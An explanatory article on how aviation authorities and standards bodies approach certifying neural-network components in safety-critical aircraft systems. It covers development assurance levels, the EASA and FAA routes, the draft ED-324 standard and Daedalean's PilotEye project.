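# Certifying safety-critical systems that use machine learning

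## What certification covers, and why learned components do not fit the usual method

Certification is an independent body's formal acceptance that a system meets the safety requirements that apply to it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it more broadly, as an outside party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets the requirements set for it. Every large passenger aeroplane is certified before it carries passengers, and the certification stays under review for as long as the type flies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union.

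In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from example data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists uses that aircraft makers have in mind, including computer vision for the pilot, following air traffic control instructions and predicting when parts will need maintenance. Few of these uses had reached service by November 2024, when *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems, and attributed the delay to safety concerns.

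### Design, control, assurance and certification

People new to the subject often confuse four activities. Designing a system means deciding what it does and what parts it has. Controlling it means making a physical thing behave as intended, and control engineers can sometimes prove that it will. For instance, a proof of stability shows that an aircraft settles back to steady flight after a gust. Development assurance is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, to a degree of confidence that suits the danger. Certification is the authority's acceptance of the result.

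Suppose an engineer proves that an autopilot's pitch controller is stable. The proof assumes that its equations describe the aircraft, that the sensors report correctly and that the computer executes the control law as written. But a programmer may have typed a minus sign for a plus, ice may block the airspeed probe, or one electrical fault may disable two channels that engineers thought were independent. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the main safety rule for aircraft systems, tells applicants to consider all such causes, as well as reasonably foreseeable errors by crews and mechanics. The stability proof is useful evidence about one item on that list, the design, and an excellent test score for a trained model has much the same standing.

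The applicant carries out assurance, and certification is the authority's judgment of that work for a particular product against a particular list of rules. A company can develop a system with great care and still hold no certificate for it.

### The order of approvals

An airliner needs several approvals in sequence, and different parties are responsible at different stages. The type certificate comes first and covers the design, including the software, operating limits and manuals. The manufacturer applies for it and shows that the design complies with each rule. After the authority issues the certificate, the manufacturer is responsible for the design as long as aircraft of that type fly. A supplier that builds a flight computer, or trains a neural network to run on it, contributes to the manufacturer's case for compliance. The network does not receive its own type certificate because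 the safety rule applies to equipment as installed on the aeroplane.

Production needs a separate approval. The manufacturer must show the authority that its factory and quality system produce aircraft that match the approved design, and each finished aircraft then receives its own airworthiness certificate. An airline needs an operator's certificate to carry paying passengers, which makes it responsible for training the crews and for flying within the approved limits and procedures.

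Continuing airworthiness lasts for the rest of the aircraft's life. The operator must keep the aircraft maintained according to approved instructions, and approved maintenance organisations do the work. The type certificate holder collects fault reports and designs corrections, which the authority can make compulsory.

These approvals depend on one another. The FAA accepts an argument that a particular catastrophe will not happen in service only if the manufacturer builds the aeroplane to the approved design and the airline operates and maintains it under approved procedures. A neural network's trained values are part of the design, so an airline that retrained the network on its own routes would be flying an unapproved design. The approval holder has to take such a change back to the authority.

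### Severity, probability and assurance level

How much evidence an applicant must provide depends on how severe the outcome could be. The unit of analysis is the failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. For large aeroplanes, the FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a maximum probability for each. The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL) usually assigned to each class, from A, the strictest, to E.

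| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
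| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers calculate the probability as an average over the whole fleet, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09, which fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as something nobody anticipates in the life of the type. The rules also forbid any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and the FAA treats the figures as a supplement to engineering judgement.

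The letters in the table indicate how rigorous development must be, not how often a component may fail. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or in the design. Engineers can measure the rate at which a pump wears out, but a mistake in a program is in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a joint project of aircraft makers, suppliers, the FAA and NASA, states that the safety assessment includes no numerical reliability for software. The assessment instead assumes that development at the assigned level is rigorous enough to keep design errors from contributing to the hazard.

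Airbus objected that an EASA rule proposal, NPA 2016-07, treated assurance levels as safety objectives in their own right. EASA partly accepted the comment and explained that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. The level for a piece of software can also differ from the one in the table, because engineers first assign a level to the function and then account for redundancy and other protections in the architecture.

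### The conventional chain

Four documents describe how developers can earn that confidence. ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, allocate them to systems and write requirements. They then validate the requirements (check that they are the right ones) and later verify that the finished system meets them.

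Its companion for safety assessment is ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, working out what would happen if each function were lost or malfunctioned. They draw fault trees that trace each bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and they look for common causes that could defeat several protections at once. Below the system level, DO-178C governs software and DO-254 governs electronic hardware. The standards body RTCA publishes both, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues equivalent texts.

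The authorities recognise these documents as acceptable means of compliance, but the documents are not law, and an applicant may propose another means. Recognition sometimes lags behind revision. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) names the previous edition, ARP4754A, which most research on machine learning also cites. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), published in June, adds recommendations on parts of the new edition that users might find unclear.

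The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes DO-178C as a set of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been satisfied. Delseny and colleagues call this process-based certification because completing a prescribed process is itself the assurance that the product complies. An applicant who cannot complete a step therefore has a problem even if the product works very well.

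### One requirement, down to code and tests

In an invented example of this chain, the system requirement is to warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet above the ground while any leg of the landing gear is not locked down. The word "descends" was added during validation, because a system built to the first draft, which lacked the word, would have sounded the warning on every take-off as soon as the crew raised the gear.

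The software team turns this into a high-level requirement: switch on the warning within 0.2 seconds when the altitude reading is valid and below 500 feet, the aircraft is descending and at least one leg reports that it is not locked. The check that the reading is valid does not appear in the system requirement. The team added it because altimeters sometimes drop out, which makes it a derived requirement, and the team must report it to the people doing the safety assessment, since the warning now stays silent whenever the altimeter fails. A low-level requirement fixes the exact logic and how often the computer evaluates it. The code is one line:

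`gear_warn = alt_valid && (alt_ft < 500) && descending && !gear_locked;`

Testers write their cases and expected results from the requirements, not the code. They try altitudes of 499, 500 and 501 feet, a faulty altimeter, and one unlocked leg. Afterwards they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This line has four conditions, and five tests are enough. In one test, all four conditions are met and the warning turns on. In each of the other four, a different condition is reversed and the warning stays off. Testing every combination would take sixteen tests.

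*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that for level A software, the links must run in both directions across system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. The downward links show that the team has implemented and tested every requirement, and the upward links show that every line of code has a reason to exist. If a programmer had left in a debugging branch that mutes the warning, no requirement-based test would reach it, and the coverage measurement would show that the branch had not been run. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) summarizes the aim of DO-178B, the previous edition, as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

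### A neural network in outline

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the node, takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for *f*, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Nodes are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, several layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Redman and colleagues illustrate this structure with a toy network of three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes each and two outputs. It has 102 weights and 20 biases, while networks that interpret images often have millions.

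Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that most certification research considers, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as camera images in which somebody has marked the runway. The training program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the marked answer. A loss function turns the discrepancy into a single number, *L*. The program then works out how *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step η in the direction that reduces it:

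*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

After many repetitions, the loss stops falling and the engineers freeze the weights. The aircraft would carry these frozen weights and the code that performs the arithmetic.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a trained network differs from the function the engineers wanted. The chosen family of networks may not contain that function. The training examples are only a sample of the situations that can arise. The training program may also fail to find the best weights even for those examples. All three problems can be present when the code has no bugs.

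### Where the chain breaks

The first difficulty is breaking down the requirements. "Find the runway" is a valid system requirement, and engineers can attach an error rate and a list of weather conditions to it. But they cannot break it down, as they did with the gear warning, into statements about the input that a programmer could implement, because nobody knows how to define a runway in terms of pixel values. That is usually why they turned to machine learning. Redman and colleagues raise the same problem for road vehicles, asking what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be.

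In practice, training data replace the missing requirements. Redman and colleagues consider them an inadequate substitute. The examples may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that they represent the inputs the system will meet. The conventional method also relies heavily on human review, especially at the higher levels, but people cannot review training data the way they review a specification, because changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer.

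Learned components also lack traceability. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), who work on vision-based landing, give several reasons in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. A model may have millions of parameters, and different subsets matter for different inputs, so no one can follow the effect of a single value on the result. The values come from data, not from physics or a requirement, and people cannot interpret the representations in the intermediate layers. An engineer can say which requirement the figure 500 in the gear warning serves, but can say only that a weight of 0.0317 in the fourth layer helped to lower the loss.

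Tracing upward from the network to its requirements is also harder, which weakens the claim that the software does nothing else. Engineers can prune a network by removing the weights and nodes that contribute least, sometimes more than 90% of them, with little effect on performance. Redman and colleagues compare this to deleting dead code from a conventional program. But pruning does not show what the remaining weights are for, and any unwanted behaviour that depends on them survives.

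Structural coverage is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is mostly a few short loops that multiply and add, so testers could reach complete statement coverage with one image and learn almost nothing about how the system behaves on the next. Different inputs run nearly the same code but produce different values in it. One small research network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, has 300 hidden nodes, each of which is either on or off for a given input. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of them can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

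Two worked cases show how much depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the objectives of DO-178C, DO-254 and ARP4754 for a supervised model that does not change in service, and finds that standard methods can meet all the applicable ones at level D. This is largely because DO-178C does not require structural coverage at level D, so the hardest questions do not arise until level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) presents its network for reading airport signs as certifiable at level C, but excludes structural coverage of the network's source code from its analysis because the measure would not be representative. It also finds that identifying the derived requirements inside the network is infeasible in practice.

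Lower confidence in a learned component also means that the architecture around it needs rethinking. Designers commonly run the same program on several computers so that the function survives when one computer fails. Redman and colleagues point out that this relies on trust in the program, since the redundancy protects against broken hardware but not against an error that every copy shares.

### Determinism

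Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks unless the team controls and records the random seeds. Delseny and colleagues describe learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones as essentially deterministic. That is a fair description of training, but many people believe that neural networks themselves are non-deterministic and therefore cannot be certified.

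A network with frozen weights performs a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and a given input always yields the same output, as Durand and colleagues state of the models they consider. Exceptions come from design choices or from the implementation. A network that kept learning in flight would change its behaviour, but *AFE 87* concluded that the first applications in commercial aviation will not do this. Some networks deliberately draw random numbers when they run. Parallel processors may add numbers in varying order and so round the last digits differently, a problem engineers already know from ordinary numerical software.

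People who call a network non-deterministic are usually worried that they cannot predict what it will do. Someone who has seen the gear warning work at 480 feet can tell from the code what it will do at 470. But two successive video frames of the same runway are different inputs, and a network may find the runway in one and miss it in the other, which nobody could have predicted by reading the weights. Determinism still helps the applicant a good deal, because a failed test will fail again when repeated, and engineers can check that the flight computer reproduces the results of the model they evaluated. The probabilities in safety arguments about such a network describe which inputs it will receive in operation.

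### The 2021 statement of concerns

In 2021, SAE International and EUROCAE published versions of a joint report on this mismatch. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, reviews the current system, software and hardware standards, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need. EUROCAE describes its version, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), numbered ER-022, as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick's *Aviation Week* article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

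Opinions differ on how much of the old method still applies. Tambon and colleagues consider most of the earlier standards inapplicable to learned software. Redman and colleagues call the current guidance necessary but insufficient, which seems more accurate. The program that loads the weights and multiplies the matrices is ordinary software, and a team can write requirements for it, trace them and measure coverage under DO-178C. DO-254 still covers the processor. The hazard assessment still starts from the function's effect on the aircraft, whatever technology performs the function. But the applicant lacks a substitute for low-level requirements and code coverage as grounds for trusting the weights, and the new rules and standards for machine learning are attempts to supply one.

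## Agreeing with the authority on the rules that apply

The applicant and the authority must agree on which rules apply to a learned component before the applicant can show that it complies with them. They record their agreement as the certification basis, the list of rules and special conditions that a particular product must satisfy. Most of this list already exists for an ordinary flight computer, but several bodies are still writing parts of it for neural networks.

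### How the two sides settle the basis

EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes a process in which the applicant first explains the design so that EASA can work out which rules apply. The two sides then agree on a programme for showing compliance with each rule. Demonstrating compliance takes longest, and EASA issues the certificate if it is satisfied with the results. For large aircraft, the applicant has five years to finish under the agreed rules, and EASA can extend the period. This protects the applicant from rule changes partway through. Guidance on machine learning has been changing faster than that. EASA published the first issue of its main guidance paper in December 2021 and proposed the third in June 2026, less than five years later.

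Most of the certification basis comes from published specifications, such as EASA's CS-25 for large aeroplanes and CS-23 for small ones. If a design has a novel feature that the specifications do not adequately cover, the authority can write a special condition, which is an additional rule for that product or kind of product. EASA wrote one for electric and hybrid propulsion, and in February 2025 it awarded Safran the first type certificate for an engine that complies with it, after a process that the agency said took eight years (EASA, 2025).

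The applicant and the authority record open questions in a document, where they set out their positions until they reach a conclusion. The FAA calls this document an issue paper, and EASA calls it a Certification Review Item (CRI). One FAA issue paper, the G-1, records the certification basis. Lilium, a German developer of air taxis, obtained a G-1 for its seven-seat aircraft when it already had a certification basis from EASA, according to FLYING's *Lilium Becomes First eVTOL Manufacturer with FAA, EASA Certification Bases*. It therefore had to meet two sets of requirements with the same design.

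A rule usually states a result, and the applicant and the authority must also agree on a means of compliance, the method for showing that the applicant has achieved it. Suppose a company wants to fit a small aeroplane with cameras and a neural network that warns the pilot of other aircraft. Existing rules already require equipment, whether a radio or a neural network, to perform its intended function and limit the danger if it fails. But neither these rules nor DO-178C specifies how many pictures of gliders the company needs, or who should check that people labelled them correctly.

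There are two ways to fill this gap. The company can propose a method for its own product and ask the authority to accept it in an issue paper, which leaves the rules unchanged. Or the authority can write a special condition that requires every such applicant to meet new objectives. The FAA has mainly taken the first approach and EASA the second.

### The special condition in Europe and Britain

EASA issued special condition SC-AI-01, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants proposed using deep neural networks in their systems. Its single operative sentence requires the applicant to comply with each applicable objective in Chapter C of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, and to plan the development accordingly. The concept paper was a discussion document with no legal force, but the special condition made those objectives compulsory for particular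 projects.

EASA's legal reason covered only two subjects. The agency found that CS-23 lacked adequate specifications for explainability (giving people understandable information about how the system reaches its results) and for assessing ethical questions. It listed training data quality and the control of learning errors among the challenges that the concept paper addresses, but did not cite them as gaps in CS-23. This fits the distinction between rules and means of compliance. The rule that equipment must work and be safe already existed, but applicants lacked a way to show that a trained model met it.

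The UK Civil Aviation Authority has published the same text as a special condition under its own cover, warning that the links lead to EU law rather than current UK rules. This gives British applicants a starting point without a separate British method. However, the text refers to the first issue of the concept paper, which covers only systems that assist a person. An applicant whose system acts by itself would need to agree on further rules with the authority.

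### The European rules in preparation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. They include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety, so that the EU must take the requirements into account whenever it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management or drones.

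EASA is drafting those rules in two stages, set out in its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first stage is a general framework, with methods of compliance and guidance, and the second is the changes that each aviation domain needs. The document lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

The general framework is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI and should maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a set of general standards for AI that helps people or shares tasks with them, covering assurance, ethics and human factors. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is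 now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual aviation domains. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. By September, according to Ryan, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

In the meantime, applicants work from the concept papers. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) sets out objectives that its foreword describes as usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can bring these objectives into a project through a CRI. Proposed Issue 03, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and described it as the last concept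 paper in its current roadmap.

For now, an applicant in Europe works from a special condition, a concept paper and the project's CRIs. The proposed specifications indicate what EASA plans to require, but EASA may still change them in response to the comments.

### EASA's levels of AI

How much an applicant must show depends partly on how the system and its user share the work. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels. The examples in the table apply its definitions.

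| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A model estimates emissions from recorded flights for annual statistics |
| 1 | Helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide | A camera system marks nearby aircraft on a display, and the pilot decides whether to turn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | A system steers an airliner along the taxiway while the pilots watch, ready to take over |
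| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A delivery drone chooses a safe place and lands there with nobody supervising |

The level depends on how the model is used. A network that finds runways in camera images is at Level 1 if it draws an outline on the pilot's display. The same network is part of a Level 2 system if the autopilot follows its output under the pilot's supervision, and part of a Level 3 system if the aircraft lands without supervision.

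These levels differ from development assurance levels, which depend on the worst effect an error could have. A display that only shows the pilot the runway's position is Level 1, but in fog an error in that position could cause a crash. EASA therefore uses both the AI level and the system's criticality to decide which objectives apply.

EASA has also set limits on what it will accept at first. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, quote its position that early applications may not use machine learning in items at DAL A or B. The models must also come from supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. They add that a learned component must meet the full rigour of the level that the safety assessment gives it, even if it is a small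 part of a larger system.

### The FAA's route through individual projects

The FAA began to examine machine learning around 2021 or 2022, a few years after EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out seven principles instead of detailed objectives. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, applicants should use existing methods except where these are clearly insufficient, and start with narrow functions of low criticality. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will approve only learned AI at first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and build the system.

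Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, took an early project through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence at little risk. It gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded an agreed means of compliance in an issue paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for specific types of equipment.

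This agreement is valuable, but it settles only how to show compliance for one function. The published account of it comes partly from Cofer, who works for Collins. The function is also an unusually easy case because the network stands in for an existing calculation, so engineers can compute the right answer for any input. An applicant with a camera system could reuse the form of the agreement but would need quite different evidence, because somebody has to establish what is in each photograph of the sky.

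In meetings with industry, the FAA has also said it wants to know how precisely any trained model reproduces the answers in its data, how large its error will probably be on new inputs, and how much statistical confidence the applicant has in that estimate. It also asks how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, whether the data cover all valid inputs, and how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it must work. The applicant would turn each of these questions into a requirement for the particular system and then produce evidence about the model as installed.

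The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean a model's output when the input lies outside the ODD. By that definition, a network that misses an aircraft in clear daylight, well inside its ODD, has made an error but has not shown unintended behaviour. Applicants who deal with both authorities need to check that both use such terms in the same sense.

Since the roadmap, the FAA's published activity has been mostly meetings and research. It held a technical exchange with industry in August 2025. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US National Transportation Library, evaluates current methods of verification and validation. It came out in June 2026 but covers research that ended in September 2024, so it contains little about how the FAA has applied the roadmap. Neither the roadmap nor this research gives an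 applicant a ready list of objectives to satisfy, and the FAA and the applicant still settle the details in the issue paper.

### The draft industry standard

Both authorities have helped write a common standard. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that published the 2021 statement of concerns has been drafting it as ARP6983/ED-324. It covers the part of development between the system level, where ARP4754B applies, and the software and hardware, where DO-178C and DO-254 apply. It does not change those three standards.

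The draft centres on the ML constituent, a defined set of one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure this set as a single unit. It may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be only part of one program. For the traffic-warning cameras, the constituent would include the network, the code that resizes each image and the code that turns the network's raw numbers into a list of aircraft.

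The first issue deliberately covers only supervised learning and models that do not change in operation, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides that the committee showed at the FAA's August meeting. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic management. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the document if the assessment leads to a level above DAL C. The first issue does not cover information security or human factors, and the committee plans to deal with reinforcement learning in a second issue.

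The publication date of ED-324 has slipped more than once. An older EUROCAE listing gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was aiming for June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting scheduled for 7 December. Three supporting reports, including one on use cases, have a target of June 2027.

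The draft's title is also less ambitious than it was in 2025. It then referred to a "process standard for development and certification approval" of products that use AI, and now refers to "development and assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

Even after publication, each authority would have to recognise the document before it became an accepted means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA and the FAA both had reservations. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and wanted it to reflect experience from real certification projects. The FAA objected that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

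The FAA's objection departs from the process-based approach of DO-178C. Engineers can at least measure how often a trained model is wrong on a sample of realistic inputs, so evidence about the product matters more. But the measurement is only as good as the sample, and judging the sample requires examining the process people used to collect and label it. The two authorities differ more in emphasis than in substance. EASA also asks for measured performance on independent data in its concept paper, and the committee describes its draft as performance-based.

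### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs back up through tests of each part to tests of the whole. The draft standard and EASA's guidance add a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, worked out the idea in joint reports published in 2020 and 2021. The FAA studied it with the same company in 2022.

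For the traffic-warning cameras, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Engineers decide what the complete system must do and how dangerous its errors could be.
2. They write requirements for the ML constituent, such as the distance at which it must detect a light aircraft, and define its ODD.
3. They collect and label images and divide them into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
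4. They choose a type of network and train it.
5. They verify the frozen model against its requirements with images that played no part in its training.
6. They prepare the model for the aircraft's computer and develop the software and hardware under the ordinary standards.
7. They check that the model on the aircraft's computer still performs as the trained one did.
8. They integrate the constituent with the cameras and display and test the complete system.

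At step 5, the middle peak of the W, the team has a verified model, but it usually runs on a powerful office computer in a programming language unsuited to an aircraft. In the second V, the team moves this model onto the aircraft. Step 7 needs its own check because the software and hardware teams can each implement their specifications correctly, yet the combination may still round numbers differently from the original model. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checking each item alone cannot establish that the combination matches the original.

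The work is less orderly than it looks in the diagram. If the test images at step 5 show that the network misses white gliders against cloud, the engineers must return to step 3 for more images, and perhaps to step 2 to narrow the conditions of use. They would then need new test images, because they have already used the old ones to improve the model.

### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

Daedalean's products are the best-documented attempt to get a learned component through civil certification at DAL C. PilotEye, for fixed-wing aircraft, uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, drones and birds, including those that do not transmit their position. It then shows them to the pilot. Ailumina Vista does the same for helicopters. AIN's *Daedalean's AI and Sensor Tech Set to Boost Aircraft Situational Awareness* (2025) reported that the company planned to install its technology first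 on helicopters flown by the Brazilian operator Helisul.

Daedalean partnered with Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer, in 2020, and in July 2021 Avidyne announced that the two were developing and certifying PilotEye together (Avidyne, 2021). They sought a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type. In May 2023, Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the target was still FAA certification that year, with concurrent validation by EASA, but that the system's novelty put the date at some risk. The magazine placed PilotEye at Level 1 because the system only informs the pilot.

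The date passed without a certificate. By June 2025 the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), a sponsored article that gives Daedalean's account. Delegations from both authorities had visited the company for several week-long reviews and had completed two of four audits. In such a series, the first two audits normally cover the plans and the development work, the third covers verification, and the fourth covers the final results. So the authorities had accepted how Daedalean intended to show that the system worked and had looked at how the company was building it, but they had yet to review most of the test evidence.

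The two authorities worked side by side so that neither would later reject a method the other had accepted. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, said in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* that they were "concurrently watching each other's progress". He also told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company had developed a method with both authorities and now had guidance from them. This was an achievement, since nobody had such a method when the project began. But agreeing on a method is only the start of the demonstration, and AOPA's article noted in 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

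In August 2025, Destinus, a European maker of military drones and missiles, announced that it would buy Daedalean. It completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). Destinus promised to continue the civil work but said the merger would greatly speed up military uses of the technology. It also put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes.

Neither PilotEye nor Ailumina Vista appears to have been certified as of early December 2026. The announcement of the sale describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified", but only in the standard paragraph about the company, which names no certificate, product or authority. No public report of a certificate for either product has followed. Both the company and the authority would have good reason to announce the first approval of such a system, so the lack of an announcement is fairly strong evidence that there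 has been none. It is not clear from this why the dates slipped. The cause may have been the unfamiliar method, ordinary problems with the product, or the new owner's priorities.

### Waiting for a standard or going ahead

Many companies must choose, as Daedalean did, whether to negotiate their own certification basis now or wait for ED-324. The main argument for waiting is cost. Without a common standard, a company that sells in Europe and America may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that this duplication could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. A standard that both authorities recognised would work as DO-178C does for software, and the existing safety agreement between the United States and the European Union would help each side accept the other's findings.

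A standard is also open to everyone, whereas an issue paper applies to one applicant, and competitors may never learn what it contains. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore ask the authorities to publish general positions on common uses. A small company that goes first pays to work out the method, and later applicants benefit from it. Early agreements may also set poor precedents. The authority has little to compare them with, and the applicant has chosen the project partly because it is easy to approve.

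Supporters of going ahead reply that a standard should be based on experience. EASA has asked that ED-324 reflect what applicants have learned in certification projects, and if everyone waited there would be no such projects. Starting with advisory functions keeps the risk low while authorities and companies learn what evidence they can produce. Delay also reduces safety if a camera would have warned a pilot about a glider that carries no transmitter. Nobody can estimate that safety benefit well until someone has shown how reliably such a system works.

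The case for going ahead is stronger for a fixed, supervised model at DAL C or D. The main steps are already the same in the concept paper and the draft standard, so an applicant who follows the W-shaped process and keeps good records of the data is unlikely to waste much work, whatever the final text contains. The applicant should still expect the first approval to take years, and should involve both authorities from the start if the product needs approval from both. For DAL A or B, waiting for the first issue of ED-324 would achieve little, because it excludes those levels and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for them. A company with a function at one of those levels can use a conventional design for the critical part, or change the architecture so that an error in the learned component has a less severe effect.

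## Setting the required reliability and limiting the effect of model errors

Before designers can make a model's errors less harmful, they need to know what each kind of error would do and how often the aircraft could tolerate it. Engineers work this out in the safety assessment, which begins before anyone trains a model. EASA's concept paper keeps the conventional assessment and adds steps for machine learning. Applicants must choose performance measures that relate to safety, list the ways the model can fail, and plan for inputs from outside the ODD. The finished system should carry no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

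### What happens if the function fails

Engineers carry out the functional hazard assessment early in the design, and later safety analyses start from the hazards they identify, as *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* explains.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) assesses Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft, both in a version that advises a pilot and in one that serves a fully autonomous aircraft.

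| Failure condition | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops working and reports the fault | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if traffic poses a threat |
| The system stops working without reporting it, and no traffic poses a threat | Major | Hazardous |
| The system stops working without reporting it, and traffic poses a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
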